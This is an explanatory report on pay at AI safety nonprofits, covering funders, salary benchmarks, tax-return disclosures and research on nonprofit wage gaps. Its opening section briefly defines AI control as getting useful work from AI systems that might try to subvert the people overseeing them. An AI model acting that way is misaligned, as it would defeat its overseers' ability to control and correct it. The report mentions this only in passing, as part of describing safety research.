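# Salaries, salary sacrifice and pay norms at AI safety nonprofits

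## Why pay is disputed at AI safety nonprofits

AI safety nonprofits work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, works on AI control, which means methods for safely getting useful work out of AI systems that might be trying to subvert the people in charge of them. METR measures what new models can do. Epoch AI publishes data on the pace of AI progress, and the Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy. Most AI safety nonprofits depend on grants and donations and spend much of that money on salaries.

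Staff at AI safety nonprofits could often earn more elsewhere, especially at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, investors valued it at a record $1.5 trillion, and many of its employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A nonprofit has no shares to give its staff, so it has to decide whether to pay them what they could earn elsewhere or to pay less and treat the difference as their contribution to the cause.

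### The organisations and their money

AI safety is a small field, with about 1,100 people working on it full time or the equivalent in September 2025. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. A similar tally for 2022 was 400. The average group had about ten people, while METR had 31 and the Centre for the Governance of AI about 40. These numbers are rough because they rest largely on organisations' websites and omit many academics who do safety research without calling it that. They also include safety teams at the labs, university groups and government bodies, so the nonprofits themselves probably employed several hundred people. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a contractor's mapping of the field that spring, found a proper census difficult because some people hold positions at several organisations, contractors are easy to miss, and an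 organisation with broader aims may give only a tenth or a quarter of its effort to AI.

Money is easier to count, because a handful of funders supply most of it. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with 2026 on course for more than $1 billion. (The organisation also directed over $1 billion in 2025, as Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported, but that was for all its causes together.) Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a small grantmaking platform, covers thirteen funders:

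| Funder | 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funds | about $32m | about $138m |
| Sum of the rows | about $570m | about $1,850m |

Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because it includes grants from a wider fund for global catastrophic risks. Even so, funding clearly rose. It roughly tripled in a year, in a field whose technical headcount had been growing by about a fifth annually. Spending will rise more slowly than these sums suggest because some of the largest grants cover several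 years. Redwood's latest grant is more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch's is $68 million over three.

In its grant budget, a nonprofit proposes how many people it wants, what it will pay them and what else it needs, such as computing power. The funder agrees to a sum, and the nonprofit sets pay within it. A funder's attitude to pay can therefore matter nearly as much as the employer's. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, encourages grantees it believes in to ask for more, including "higher salaries to compete for top talent".

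Within a fixed budget, higher pay leaves less money for other hires and projects. Suppose a nonprofit has $3 million a year for staff. It can employ twenty people if each costs $150,000, or twelve if each costs $250,000. The higher rate is worth paying only if the twelve achieve at least as much in total as the twenty would have, which means at least two-thirds more per person on average. The calculation changes if the nonprofit could never have filled twenty posts at the lower rate, or if the funder would cover the rise with new money. Much of the disagreement about pay is about whether those two conditions hold.

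### The two positions

One side holds that nonprofits should pay market salaries, meaning what workers could earn elsewhere, because skilled people are scarcer than money. The market figure depends heavily on which other jobs one compares. Schubert (2022), in *Remuneration in effective altruism*, argued that average pay should be substantial because its effects on recruitment and motivation outweigh its cost, and that funders should pay extra to draw people into the jobs where they would do the most good. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* uses textbook supply and demand to reach a similar conclusion, that employers whose pay is uncompetitive should expect to run short of staff.

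Recent evidence supports the claim of scarcity. MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior people who can supervise others was holding organisations back. Coefficient Giving also reports more promising projects than people to carry them out. But the MATS interviews describe extremely selective hiring that shuts out promising newcomers, which means the shortage is of experienced people. An employer could therefore accept the scarcity argument for senior posts and reject it for junior ones. A shortage also doesn't prove that higher pay would fix it. The head of one small charity, replying to Schubert, pointed out that a well-paying organisation may just draw the better candidates away from others, and asked for evidence that higher pay brings in new ones. Schubert agreed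 that he had only anecdotes and called for proper research.

The boldest argument for high pay in the same exchange came from Thomas Kwa, a commenter, who suggested that salaries are perhaps one or two per cent of what the best safety work is worth. If so, even a slight improvement in the quality of the work would justify doubling someone's pay. The charity head objected that an employer can spend only its budget, however many millions its work may be worth. That objection seems right for an organisation on a fixed grant, because doubling one salary means giving up another hire, whose work would also have been worth fifty or a hundred times their salary. Schubert replied that budgets are not fixed, and that funders should reason as Kwa does when they decide how much to give. The argument therefore applies much better to funders who have money they cannot place than to managers with a fixed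 budget.

Advocates of pay restraint argue partly that lower pay makes donated money go further. *Consider earning less*, a mid-2023 forum post addressed to people who expect powerful AI soon, argues that if each of them accepted lower pay, more people could work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* adds that very able people often fail to get these jobs, and that the employers want some skills, such as those of philosophers and student organisers, that pay poorly on the open market. For philosophers, matching market rates might well mean a pay cut.

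Another argument for pay restraint is that higher pay can change who applies and who stays, which is known as a selection effect. Ozden (2022), in *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, worried that high salaries would attract people who care less about the mission and eventually change an organisation's decisions and culture. This is plausible in a ten-person organisation, where a researcher often chooses the research question and an operations manager may choose the next colleague. Willingness to live on little may also be a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because people without it would find the act too hard. MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, gave the example of living on rice and beans, which is easier for someone sincere than for someone who is faking. He also saw drawbacks to relying on such signals, since few people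 want to live that way forever and the early movement had turned away others with a great deal to offer. Someone with medical bills, children or student debt may be as committed as anyone and still have to refuse a low-paid job.

A commenter on *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, a 2022 forum discussion, attributed the dispute to two different views of the people involved. If they are a network of people already committed to the cause, high salaries seem odd, because members will just donate the excess, minus transaction costs, and the money may attract outsiders who dilute the group. Competitive pay is normal if they are a profession trying to recruit from the rest of the world. AI safety nonprofits have been moving from the network towards the profession, which may be why people who agree about nearly everything else still disagree about pay.

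Many people take a position in between. Ozden suggests paying about 80 per cent of the market rate. Others propose paying according to need, or offering a full salary and letting staff hand some of it back. Another option is a salary that demands no undue sacrifice but is not the main reason to take the job, as at Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes a pledge to donate a tenth of one's income.

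### How the norm moved

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good, funds and staffs much of AI safety, and the field's habit of modest pay came from the movement. The habit began as a lack of money. In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's first organisations, rented a poorly lit basement room in an Oxford estate agent's for about a dozen people. MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, recalls that starting salaries were £15,000 a year before tax and that lunch was always baguettes and hummus. The centre could pay staff only because he had lent it £7,000, his entire savings.

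By 2021 money was no longer scarce. *Is effective altruism growing?* estimated that donors had committed around $46 billion to the movement's causes, and found that the money had been growing faster than the number of people available to use it. Much of the new wealth came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion in the spring of 2022 and intended to give away essentially all of it. In May 2022 MacAskill concluded that frugality had become less valuable for the movement, and that saving time and raising productivity had become more valuable. Schubert wrote that pay had already been rising for a couple of years, and he wanted it to keep rising. Ozden published his warning in June 2022.

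MacAskill had noted that the total could fall a long way if FTX crashed. FTX collapsed in November 2022, which added a practical reason for pay restraint that had been missing in the spring. *Consider earning less* appeared when staff feared redundancies, and compared a voluntary pay cut to *Kurzarbeit*, the German practice of cutting hours and pay in a downturn to save jobs. In January 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a former Google employee at a nonprofit who blogs as jefftk, still described a "tighter funding climate" in *Voluntary Salary Reduction*. Funding for AI safety was not uniformly tight, however. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, stayed between $33 million and $41 million a year from 2023 to 2025, while Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments in 2025.

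Funding grew in 2026 and may grow further. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, though Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety rather than global health or other causes.

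A nonprofit that raises pay using grants from donors whose wealth depends on AI labs may struggle to sustain it if the labs lose value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how the field would fare if the labs lost some 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz too have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Rising lab shares make rival job offers more valuable and also increase the wealth behind the grants, and a crash would reduce both. But salaries are much harder to cut than to raise, and the years after FTX's collapse are recent enough for managers to remember.

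### Terms, and what remains to settle

The pay gap is the difference between a worker's pay and a named market benchmark. Salary sacrifice means knowingly accepting less than one could earn, for the sake of the work. In Britain the phrase also refers to an unrelated payroll arrangement in which an employee swaps part of a salary for benefits such as pension contributions. A voluntary salary reduction is narrower, and means that an employee asks for less than the employer has already offered. Kaufman asked for a cut of $15,000 a year, or 10 per cent, in January 2025. He had earlier made a salary sacrifice in the broader sense by leaving Google.

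In December 2024, someone asked Giving What We Can whether a person who turns down a job at twice the pay in order to do good is, in spirit, already donating half. In *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week*, Moore (2024) distinguished opportunity cost (the better-paid job someone passes up) from active sacrifice (the part of an available salary they decline). Only active sacrifice counts towards the pledge, partly because an employer's offer is on paper, while the salary someone might have earned in another career is a guess. Kaufman counts neither towards his own giving target.

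How much an AI safety nonprofit should pay depends on how wide the pay gap is, which employers it is measured against, and how much of it workers actually give up, since some would take a lower salary anyway for research freedom or a mission they believe in. It also depends on whether turning down a dollar of salary does as much good as earning and donating it. The argument for market pay depends on whether higher salaries attract better staff, and the argument for restraint depends on whether modest salaries attract committed people rather than just those who can afford to accept them. Under either approach, labs can outbid any charity, and smaller nonprofits may lose staff when a richer one raises its pay.

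## What "market salary" means and what safety nonprofits pay

Two people who know a research engineer's salary can disagree about whether it matches the market if one compares it with pay at other charities and the other with pay at Anthropic. Advice to pay the market rate, or some percentage of it, is of little use unless it specifies which employers to compare with.

### Five benchmarks

The narrowest benchmark is the peer rate, which is what similar nonprofits pay for the same role. FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, bases staff salaries on those at organisations of similar size, field, location and nonprofit status, according to its 2024 tax return, republished by the data site Siviq. The peer rate helps identify an employer whose pay is out of line with the rest, but it can't show whether they all pay too little or too much, because they may have copied one another.

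A worker's last salary is easy to check, but it can be a poor guide to what the person could earn now. Someone fresh from a doctorate may have been living on a student stipend. A programmer who left a big technology company during a hiring boom might not be able to earn as much now.

A worker's best current offer is the highest-paid job they could take today. Its salary comes closest to what they give up by working at a nonprofit, but it is hard to know because most people don't apply for jobs they don't intend to take.

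The lab rate is what a frontier lab pays for the same role, including shares. It comes up often in AI safety because labs and nonprofits want many of the same people. But it reflects what a particular worker could earn elsewhere only if a lab would hire them.

The employer's limit is the most a nonprofit would pay rather than lose someone. It depends on how much better that person is than the next candidate, how long the post would stay empty and how much money the nonprofit has. Thomas Kwa's argument for very high pay concerns this limit, not what other employers would pay. Managers may not know their limit until somebody threatens to leave.

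Suppose that a research engineer at a safety nonprofit earns $190,000, and that the five benchmarks are as follows:

| Benchmark | Amount | How the $190,000 salary compares |
|---|---|---|
| Peer rate | $150,000 | $40,000 above |
| Last salary, at a small software company | $170,000 | $20,000 above |
| Best current offer, from a start-up | $240,000 | $50,000 below |
| Lab rate | $400,000 | $210,000 below |
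| Employer's limit | $260,000 | $70,000 below |

A donor comparing charities can fairly call this engineer overpaid by $40,000, and a recruiter at a lab can fairly call the same engineer underpaid by $210,000. The other figures are more useful for predicting whether the nonprofit would match an outside offer. It would match the start-up's offer of $240,000, which is below its limit, but not a lab's offer of $400,000.

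The effect of a pay rule also depends on which employers count as the market. Ozden's suggestion of 80 per cent of the market rate would cut this engineer's pay to $120,000 if the market means similar nonprofits, but raise it to $320,000 if it means labs. Someone who supports pay restraint but uses labs as the benchmark could therefore end up proposing a very large raise.

The example is invented, but its nonprofit figures are realistic. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, paid three research engineers $144,000, $153,000 and $192,000 in 2024, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page in a database of nonprofit pay. The lab figure may well be too low for a senior person. Zero G Talent's *AI safety trust and integrity roles proliferate as a standalone career track*, a post on a recruitment site, puts pay for senior technical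 safety researchers at top labs at $500,000 to more than $1 million, including shares.

### What Form 990 discloses and omits

Most public evidence about the peer rate comes from Form 990, the yearly tax return that US nonprofits must make public. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, an organisation must list all its current officers, directors and trustees, even those it doesn't pay. It must also list up to 20 key employees, who have certain responsibilities and earn more than $150,000, and the five best-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000. If a listed person's total pay exceeds $150,000, the organisation must also fill in a schedule that separates base salary from bonuses and benefits.

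These rules leave out most junior staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, had 28 employees in 2024, and 15 of them received more than $100,000, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). At FAR.AI, 6 of 22 employees did. Even a researcher earning $140,000 can be missing from the list if five colleagues outside the leadership earn more.

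The employee counts exaggerate how many people have low salaries, though, because they include people who worked at the organisation for only part of the year. FAR.AI's 16 employees who were paid less than $100,000 received roughly $1 million in total, or about $62,000 each on average. FAR.AI's spending on staff more than doubled that year, so many of the 16 had probably joined partway through.

Even when a tax return names an employee and gives their pay, the figure can mislead if they worked only part of the year. *Redwood Research Group Inc*, from ProPublica's free database of nonprofit tax returns, shows that Redwood paid one researcher $141,000 in 2024. The researcher left in July, and a full year at the same rate would have come to about $240,000.

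The form can also mislead because some people draw pay from two linked organisations, and it puts the second sum in a separate column. Redwood's finance chief received $146,000 from Redwood in 2023 and $104,000 from a related organisation. Six people at METR had between $52,000 and $94,000 in that column in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Anyone who copied only the main column would make these people's pay look much lower than it was.

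Young organisations may have no pay records of their own, because many start under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives a project's money and handles its paperwork. MATS Research worked this way until 2024, as MATS's *Financial Transparency* explains, and its sponsor was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). The 2023 pay of the two MATS co-directors, $155,000 and $143,000, therefore appears in Lucido's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* and not under MATS. A sponsor's return can also include the pay of people who run sponsored projects. One of the six best-paid people on FAR.AI's 2024 return, at $165,000, directed a project that FAR.AI sponsored.

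Contractors' pay is harder to trace than employees' pay. An organisation has to list only its five highest-paid contractors, and only those paid more than $100,000. This matters for organisations like FAR.AI, whose disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*, states that it uses both contractors and employees.

The form also records what people received, not what their employers offered them. An executive whose board set a salary of $150,000 looks the same on the form as one who turned down $250,000 and asked for $150,000. The form also omits a person's last salary and best outside offer, so the returns provide some evidence of the peer rate but very little of what an individual gave up.

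An organisation that pays someone $300,000 was evidently willing to pay at least that much, but how much more it would have paid is private.

The returns also arrive late. A MIRI officer signed its 2024 return in November 2025, and the latest return FAR.AI has posted is also for 2024. Funding for the field has grown a lot since then, and pay may have risen with it.

### Kidd's dataset

Ryan Kidd of MATS Research published the broadest collection of these records in June 2025 in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, a thread of short forum posts. MATS was reviewing its own salaries and wanted to know what comparable employers paid. Kidd scraped ProPublica's database for the declared pay of staff at many AI safety and effective altruism organisations from 2019 to 2023. MATS also consulted Payfactors, a commercial source of salary data.

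Kidd concluded that employees at these organisations were "highly compensated", though unevenly. In 2023 the mode, or most common level of pay, was about $178,000. He found that pay roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which has a hump at the lower end and a long tail of high earners. In such a distribution the median, which is the pay of the person in the middle, is higher than the mode. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of pay, the mode is e^(μ−σ²) and the median is e^μ. With a σ of 0.4, for example, a mode of $178,000 would go with a median of about $209,000.

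Reading it as typical pay for everyone at these organisations would be a bigger mistake. Kidd acknowledged that the data omit many people earning less than $100,000, but thought this made little difference to the yearly medians because the distribution peaks well above that level. That reasoning is weak because the distribution includes only people selected by the disclosure rules, which select from the top of the pay scale. Its shape can't show how many people are paid less than those it includes.

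The six people listed on FAR.AI's 2024 return had a median of about $163,000 including benefits, but the median for all 22 employees was no more than $100,000, because 16 of them received that much or less. Part-year staff account for only some of the difference. At MIRI, slightly more than half the employees received over $100,000, so leaving out the others would matter less there.

The $178,000 figure also depends on which organisations Kidd included. He left out OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which he did not regard as an AI safety nonprofit and whose best-paid staff worked for the company. He kept the nonprofit staff of Coefficient Giving, although he suspected that a separate company paid its highest earners. The figure covers executives, grantmakers, engineers and others, at employers that don't all work on AI. It can be compared with the peer rate for a fairly senior person, but it isn't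 the rate for any particular job. A research engineer who wants to know whether $150,000 is fair would learn more from the pay of other research engineers.

Kidd's finding that pay is uneven is more reliable, because the same disclosure rules apply to every organisation. His example was Redwood and FAR.AI, which he described as similar in size. Redwood's chief executive received about $282,000 in 2023, including benefits, while FAR.AI's received $150,000, according to Lucido's *FAR AI INC*. The gap between researchers was larger. Redwood's best-paid member of technical staff received $322,000, and a FAR.AI research scientist received $116,000. The two organisations were less alike than Kidd's description implies, because although their revenues were close, at $10 million and $8.1 million, Redwood spent $12.6 million that year and FAR.AI spent $2.8 million. The researchers may also have differed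 greatly in experience and skill, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap in their pay.

Kidd guessed that pay varied mainly because some organisations had more funding than others, and that inconsistent pay policies might also play a part. Both guesses imply that the peer rate is a wide range, so an employer could defend almost any salary between $116,000 and $322,000 by choosing which peer to compare itself with.

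### Pay in the 2024 returns

The 2024 returns update Kidd's data by a year. The table compares CAIS, Redwood and FAR.AI with the EleutherAI Institute, a nonprofit that studies the inner workings and alignment of AI models. EleutherAI pays noticeably less, as Lucido's *The EleutherAI Institute* shows. The pay figures include benefits and leave out the researcher who left Redwood in July.

| Organisation | Role | Pay in 2024 |
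|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Executive director | $321,000 |
| CAIS | Policy lead | $213,000 |
| CAIS | Research engineers | $144,000, $153,000 and $192,000 |
| CAIS | Director | $168,000 |
| CAIS | Project manager | $164,000 |
| Redwood | Chief scientist | $323,000 |
| Redwood | Chief executive | $283,000 |
| FAR.AI | Chief executive | $238,000 |
| FAR.AI | Chief operating officer | $191,000 |
| FAR.AI | Director of its shared office | $161,000 |
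| FAR.AI | Research scientist | $144,000 |
| FAR.AI | Research engineer | $141,000 |
| EleutherAI Institute | Lead researcher | $165,000 |
| EleutherAI Institute | Lead engineer | $125,000 |
| EleutherAI Institute | Senior researcher | $111,000 |
| EleutherAI Institute | Researcher | $104,000 |

The CAIS figures deserve some caution, since Lucido also gives the organisation's total expenses for the year as $0, which can't be right.

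Leaders' pay was closer together in 2024 than in 2023. The gap between the chief executives of Redwood and FAR.AI fell from $132,000 to $46,000, because FAR.AI's received a rise of almost 60 per cent while Redwood's pay hardly changed. FAR.AI also paid its research scientist about a quarter more and its chief operating officer about 14 per cent more. The highest pay on CAIS's return rose from $221,000 to $321,000.

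FAR.AI's revenue tripled in the same year, to $24.3 million, which fits Kidd's guess that pay follows funding. Redwood fits it less well, because its two highest earners kept their salaries even though its revenue fell from $10 million to $22,000 and it lived on its reserves. Its spending still dropped from $12.6 million to $2.9 million. Four technical staff had left during 2023, and the return shows wages for little more than three people. Perhaps salaries rise more readily when funding grows than they fall when it shrinks, although two organisations over two years are thin evidence for that. Redwood has since received a large new grant, so its circumstances are now very different from those in its 2024 return.

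Researchers' pay still varied about threefold, from $104,000 at the EleutherAI Institute to $323,000 at Redwood. Some of this reflects seniority, since a chief scientist and a researcher do different jobs. But titles explain less than one might expect. Redwood's chief scientist earned practically the same in 2023, when their title was member of technical staff. In 2022, Redwood paid five members of technical staff between $212,000 and $385,000 before benefits. The engineer on $190,000 in the earlier example would have been the lowest paid of that group, but would have earned more than any engineer at FAR.AI or the EleutherAI Institute in 2024.

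Where a tax return lists both policy staff and engineers, the policy staff earned at least as much. CAIS's policy lead earned more than any of its three research engineers. At BERI in 2023, a senior policy analyst received $205,000, while two machine learning engineers received $182,000 and $151,000. These figures are for individuals, and the policy staff may have been more senior. If the pattern holds more widely, a policy analyst and an engineer with equal pay at a nonprofit could still face very different gaps between that pay and what they could earn elsewhere, because the analyst's best alternative may be a think tank or a government department, while the engineer's may be an AI lab.

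### Advertised pay in 2026

Job advertisements are more current than tax returns, and they cover people whom the returns miss. They also state what an employer is prepared to offer a newcomer, before anyone has negotiated or asked for a cut. Mediabistro's *Open roles at Center for AI Safety*, from a jobs site for the media industry, shows these ranges for communications work at CAIS in 2026:

| Role | Advertised pay |
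|---|---|
| Head of video | $110,000 to $190,000 |
| Social media and community lead | $120,000 to $160,000 |
| Newsletter editor, part time | $80,000 to $110,000 |

A newsletter editor paid at the bottom of that range would never appear by name on a Form 990. The top of the range for the head of video is 73 per cent above the bottom, which suggests that CAIS would consider candidates with very different levels of experience. All three ranges can be compared with the peer rate for communications staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, where living costs are high. They are of little use for judging research pay, or what a charity in a cheaper city should offer. The salary CAIS names to a successful candidate is a current offer, which can be compared with offers from newspapers, film companies or technology firms.

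Advertised pay leans towards experienced people too. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Forty-six per cent had an explicitly senior title, and only 6 per cent were open to people early in their careers. An average of advertised salaries is therefore a poor guide to what a graduate should expect, for much the same reason as an average from the tax returns. The count covers only organisations with public job feeds that a program can read, and many senior jobs are never advertised.

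Small organisations tend to compare their pay with that of technology companies. *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, describes employers with fewer than 50 staff whose salaries "can't compete with big tech companies". That is clearly true for an engineer on $125,000 at the EleutherAI Institute, but less clear for cash pay at the top of Redwood's scale. Zero G Talent found Anthropic advertising a product manager's job at $305,000 to $385,000, and Redwood's chief scientist was already within that range in 2024. The comparison is rough because the jobs and years differ, and it leaves out the shares that a lab can add.

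## How much of the pay gap is a sacrifice

The research engineer in the invented example earns $190,000 a year at a safety nonprofit, $210,000 less than a frontier lab pays for the same role. The engineer may be sacrificing less than that for the cause. Perhaps no lab would have hired them. They may also prefer the nonprofit for selfish reasons, such as choosing their own research questions or having their evenings free.

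The labour-donation hypothesis is that people accept lower pay because they care about the good their work does for others. A compensating differential is the part of a pay gap that makes up for one job being more pleasant, secure or interesting than another. A worker who could not have got the better-paid job gives up no pay by taking the lower-paid one.

Economists often treat labour donation as a kind of compensating differential, as Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston do in *Nonprofit Wages* (2017), a review with new estimates. A worker who enjoys helping people accepts lower pay in return for that enjoyment, just as another worker might for a short commute. This approach works for predicting wages, but it does not distinguish a gift from a purchase. For that reason, it is more useful here to treat satisfaction from helping others as part of the cause, and to reserve "job benefits" for things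 the worker would want even if the work helped nobody.

### Splitting the gap into parts

The split requires one figure that no pay record contains, the worker's break-even salary. This is the nonprofit salary at which the job would be just as good for them as their best alternative, leaving aside the good it does. The gap then has three parts:

Pay gap = (benchmark − best offer) + (best offer − break-even salary) + (break-even salary − actual pay)

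The pay gap consists of pay the worker could not have earned elsewhere, the value of the job's benefits, and the sacrifice.

The engineer's best offer was $240,000, from a start-up. Suppose the nonprofit's work is interesting enough that, on self-interest alone, they would be just as happy there on $215,000. Then $160,000 of the $210,000 gap with the lab rate was not available to them, $25,000 is offset by the more interesting work, and the remaining $25,000 is a sacrifice. The sacrifice is about an eighth of the gap with the lab rate and half of the gap with the start-up's offer.

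Either of the last two parts can be negative. If the start-up had the better colleagues and equipment, the break-even salary might be $260,000, and the sacrifice would be $70,000, which is more than the $50,000 difference in pay. If the break-even salary were $180,000, the engineer would make no sacrifice and would be $10,000 better off at the nonprofit.

### Pay gaps between nonprofits and companies

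Most economic research on the subject starts with the whole American workforce. In *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, Preston (1989) proposed that people accept less than the market wage at nonprofits in return for the chance to produce social benefits. She estimated that managers and professionals earned about 18 per cent less at nonprofits, and clerical and sales staff about 5 per cent less. The pattern fits this labour-donation theory, since managers have more influence than typists over the good an organisation does. But Preston warned that less able workers might be choosing nonprofits, which would produce a pay gap even if no one were making a sacrifice.

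Her data did not record whether an employer was a nonprofit, so she had to infer it from the industry. Later surveys asked. Leete (2001), in *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?*, used the 1990 census, with 4.1 million private-sector employees. Ruhm and Borkoski (2000), in *Compensation in the Nonprofit Sector*, an early version of a paper published in 2003, used a monthly government survey of households, as did Hirsch and colleagues. Johnston and Johnston (2020), in *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?*, used the tax records of every worker in Florida. The estimates depend heavily on who is compared with whom:

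| Study | Comparison | Nonprofit pay relative to for-profit pay |
|---|---|---|
| Leete, 1990 | Similar workers, same detailed industry and occupation | Zero or slightly higher |
| Ruhm and Borkoski, 1994–98 | Similar workers | 11% lower |
| | Similar workers, same occupation group | 14% lower |
| | Similar workers, same industry group | About equal |
| | Same worker, changing sector | 2–4% lower |
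| Hirsch and colleagues, 1994–2015 | All workers | 7% higher |
| | Similar workers | About 5% lower |
| | Similar workers, same detailed occupation | About 5% lower |
| | Same worker, changing sector | About equal |
| Johnston and Johnston, 2003–12 | Different workers | 5.5% lower |
| | Same worker, changing sector | About 1% lower |

Nonprofit staff earn more than other workers on average because they are older and have more education, but they earn less than workers of similar age and education. Controlling for occupation does little to shrink this gap, but controlling for industry can remove it, as Ruhm and Borkoski found using only seven industry categories. Many nonprofit jobs are in fields that pay poorly in general, such as social services and religion, and a nurse earns about as much at a nonprofit hospital as at a for-profit one.

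But the industry comparison may hide some labour donation. A nurse at a for-profit hospital may also have given up a better-paid career to look after the sick. Ruhm and Borkoski expected smaller pay gaps within an industry partly because employers that do the same work tend to produce similar social benefits. They also cautioned that very fine categories (Leete used up to about 20,000 combinations of industry and occupation) can hide the effect of nonprofit status, since one type of employer dominates many of them. Putting AI safety nonprofits and AI labs in the same "AI research" industry makes sense only if their work does similar good, and many people who choose the nonprofits think it doesn't.

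Following the same worker between sectors gives a better estimate of the sacrifice, because it removes lasting differences in ability. Johnston and Johnston compared 178,195 moves between nonprofits and companies with moves from one company to another. They attributed about 80 per cent of the 5.5 per cent gap to the workers themselves and the other 20 per cent to a true nonprofit penalty. On average, then, most of the gap was money that nonprofit workers could not have earned at a company.

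This method has its own bias: people usually change jobs when the new offer is good, so those who move into nonprofits may have had unusually generous offers. Ruhm and Borkoski found that pay rose 4 per cent for people leaving nonprofits and fell only 2 per cent for people joining them. This is the expected pattern, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The most committed workers may never appear in such data, because they join a nonprofit early and stay. The Florida records also omit hours and working conditions, so workers may accept even the 1 per cent penalty partly in exchange for an easier job.

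Hirsch and colleagues concluded that the change in pay could be near zero even if some workers would accept less. Suppose a charity needs twenty engineers and only ten would work for less out of conviction. If it pays one rate for the role, it must pay enough to attract the other ten, and the committed ten receive that rate too. Hirsch and colleagues cite Daniel Jones's finding, from the 2000 census, that nonprofit pay was lower where nonprofits had a small share of the jobs, and no lower where they had a large share and presumably ran out of willing workers. AI safety nonprofits employ so few people that they might fill general engineering and operations posts entirely with people willing to accept less. The shortage of experienced research leads suggests that they can't do the same for those roles.

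### Lawyers, executives and other high earners

An average across nurses, clergy and care workers is a poor guide to the pay of machine learning engineers. The Florida data are more useful because they show how the nonprofit pay penalty varies with pay. Workers in the bottom quarter earned slightly more at nonprofits, while the pay penalty was 10 per cent at the 95th percentile and 7.5 per cent at the 99th. Johnston and Johnston suggest that senior people may accept less pay in exchange for influence over an organisation's direction, or that boards may fear the tax authority's penalties for excessive pay. That influence could be a job benefit or a way to serve the cause, depending on why the person wants it.

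Law is probably the closest parallel among the industries, because a lawyer can use much the same skills for a corporate client or for a cause. In 1983 the economist Burton Weisbrod found that public-interest lawyers earned at least 20 per cent less than those in private practice, knew it, and expected the difference to last. He took this as evidence that the two groups had different preferences. Five years later John Goddeeris reanalysed the same data and concluded that the public-interest lawyers would have earned no more in private practice, which would mean they had sacrificed no pay. Johnston and Johnston later found that the same person earned 13 per cent less in nonprofit legal work, and 17 per cent less when they compared only moves that began at for-profit legal employers. This supports Weisbrod, although the lower pay could reflect shorter hours rather than devotion to a cause.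 The pay penalty at social advocacy groups was only 2 per cent, so working for a mission doesn't always mean taking a large pay cut.

Executive pay offers more direct evidence of labour donation. According to Temple University's *Do nonprofit CEOs donate labor* (2025), many nonprofits coped with rising minimum wages partly because their chief executives took pay cuts. The cuts were larger among executives whom the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the cause. An executive who takes a cut so that the charity can raise its lowest wages is acting much like a donor. But the researchers had to infer how strongly executives believed in the cause, and an executive may also accept a cut to keep the job.

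The pay gap can also change without anyone becoming more or less generous. Hirsch and colleagues estimate that similar workers earned about 8 per cent less at nonprofits in 2001, after several years of fast wage growth at companies, but only 2 per cent less in 2012 and 2014, after a slump. A boom in lab pay would likewise widen the gap for every safety researcher, including those no lab would hire.

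### What scientists will pay for freedom

For scientists, one compensating differential is the pay they give up for the freedom to publish. Stern's 2004 study, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured it by comparing the job offers each scientist received. Ordinary salary data mislead because the best scientists often get both higher pay and more freedom. For example, a strong biologist might have offers of $120,000 from a firm that forbids publishing and $100,000 from one that allows it, while a weaker biologist has offers of $80,000 and $70,000. If the first chooses to publish and the second doesn't, salary records will show the publishing scientist earning $20,000 more. Comparing each biologist's own offers shows that publishing cost the first $20,000 and would have cost the second $10,000.

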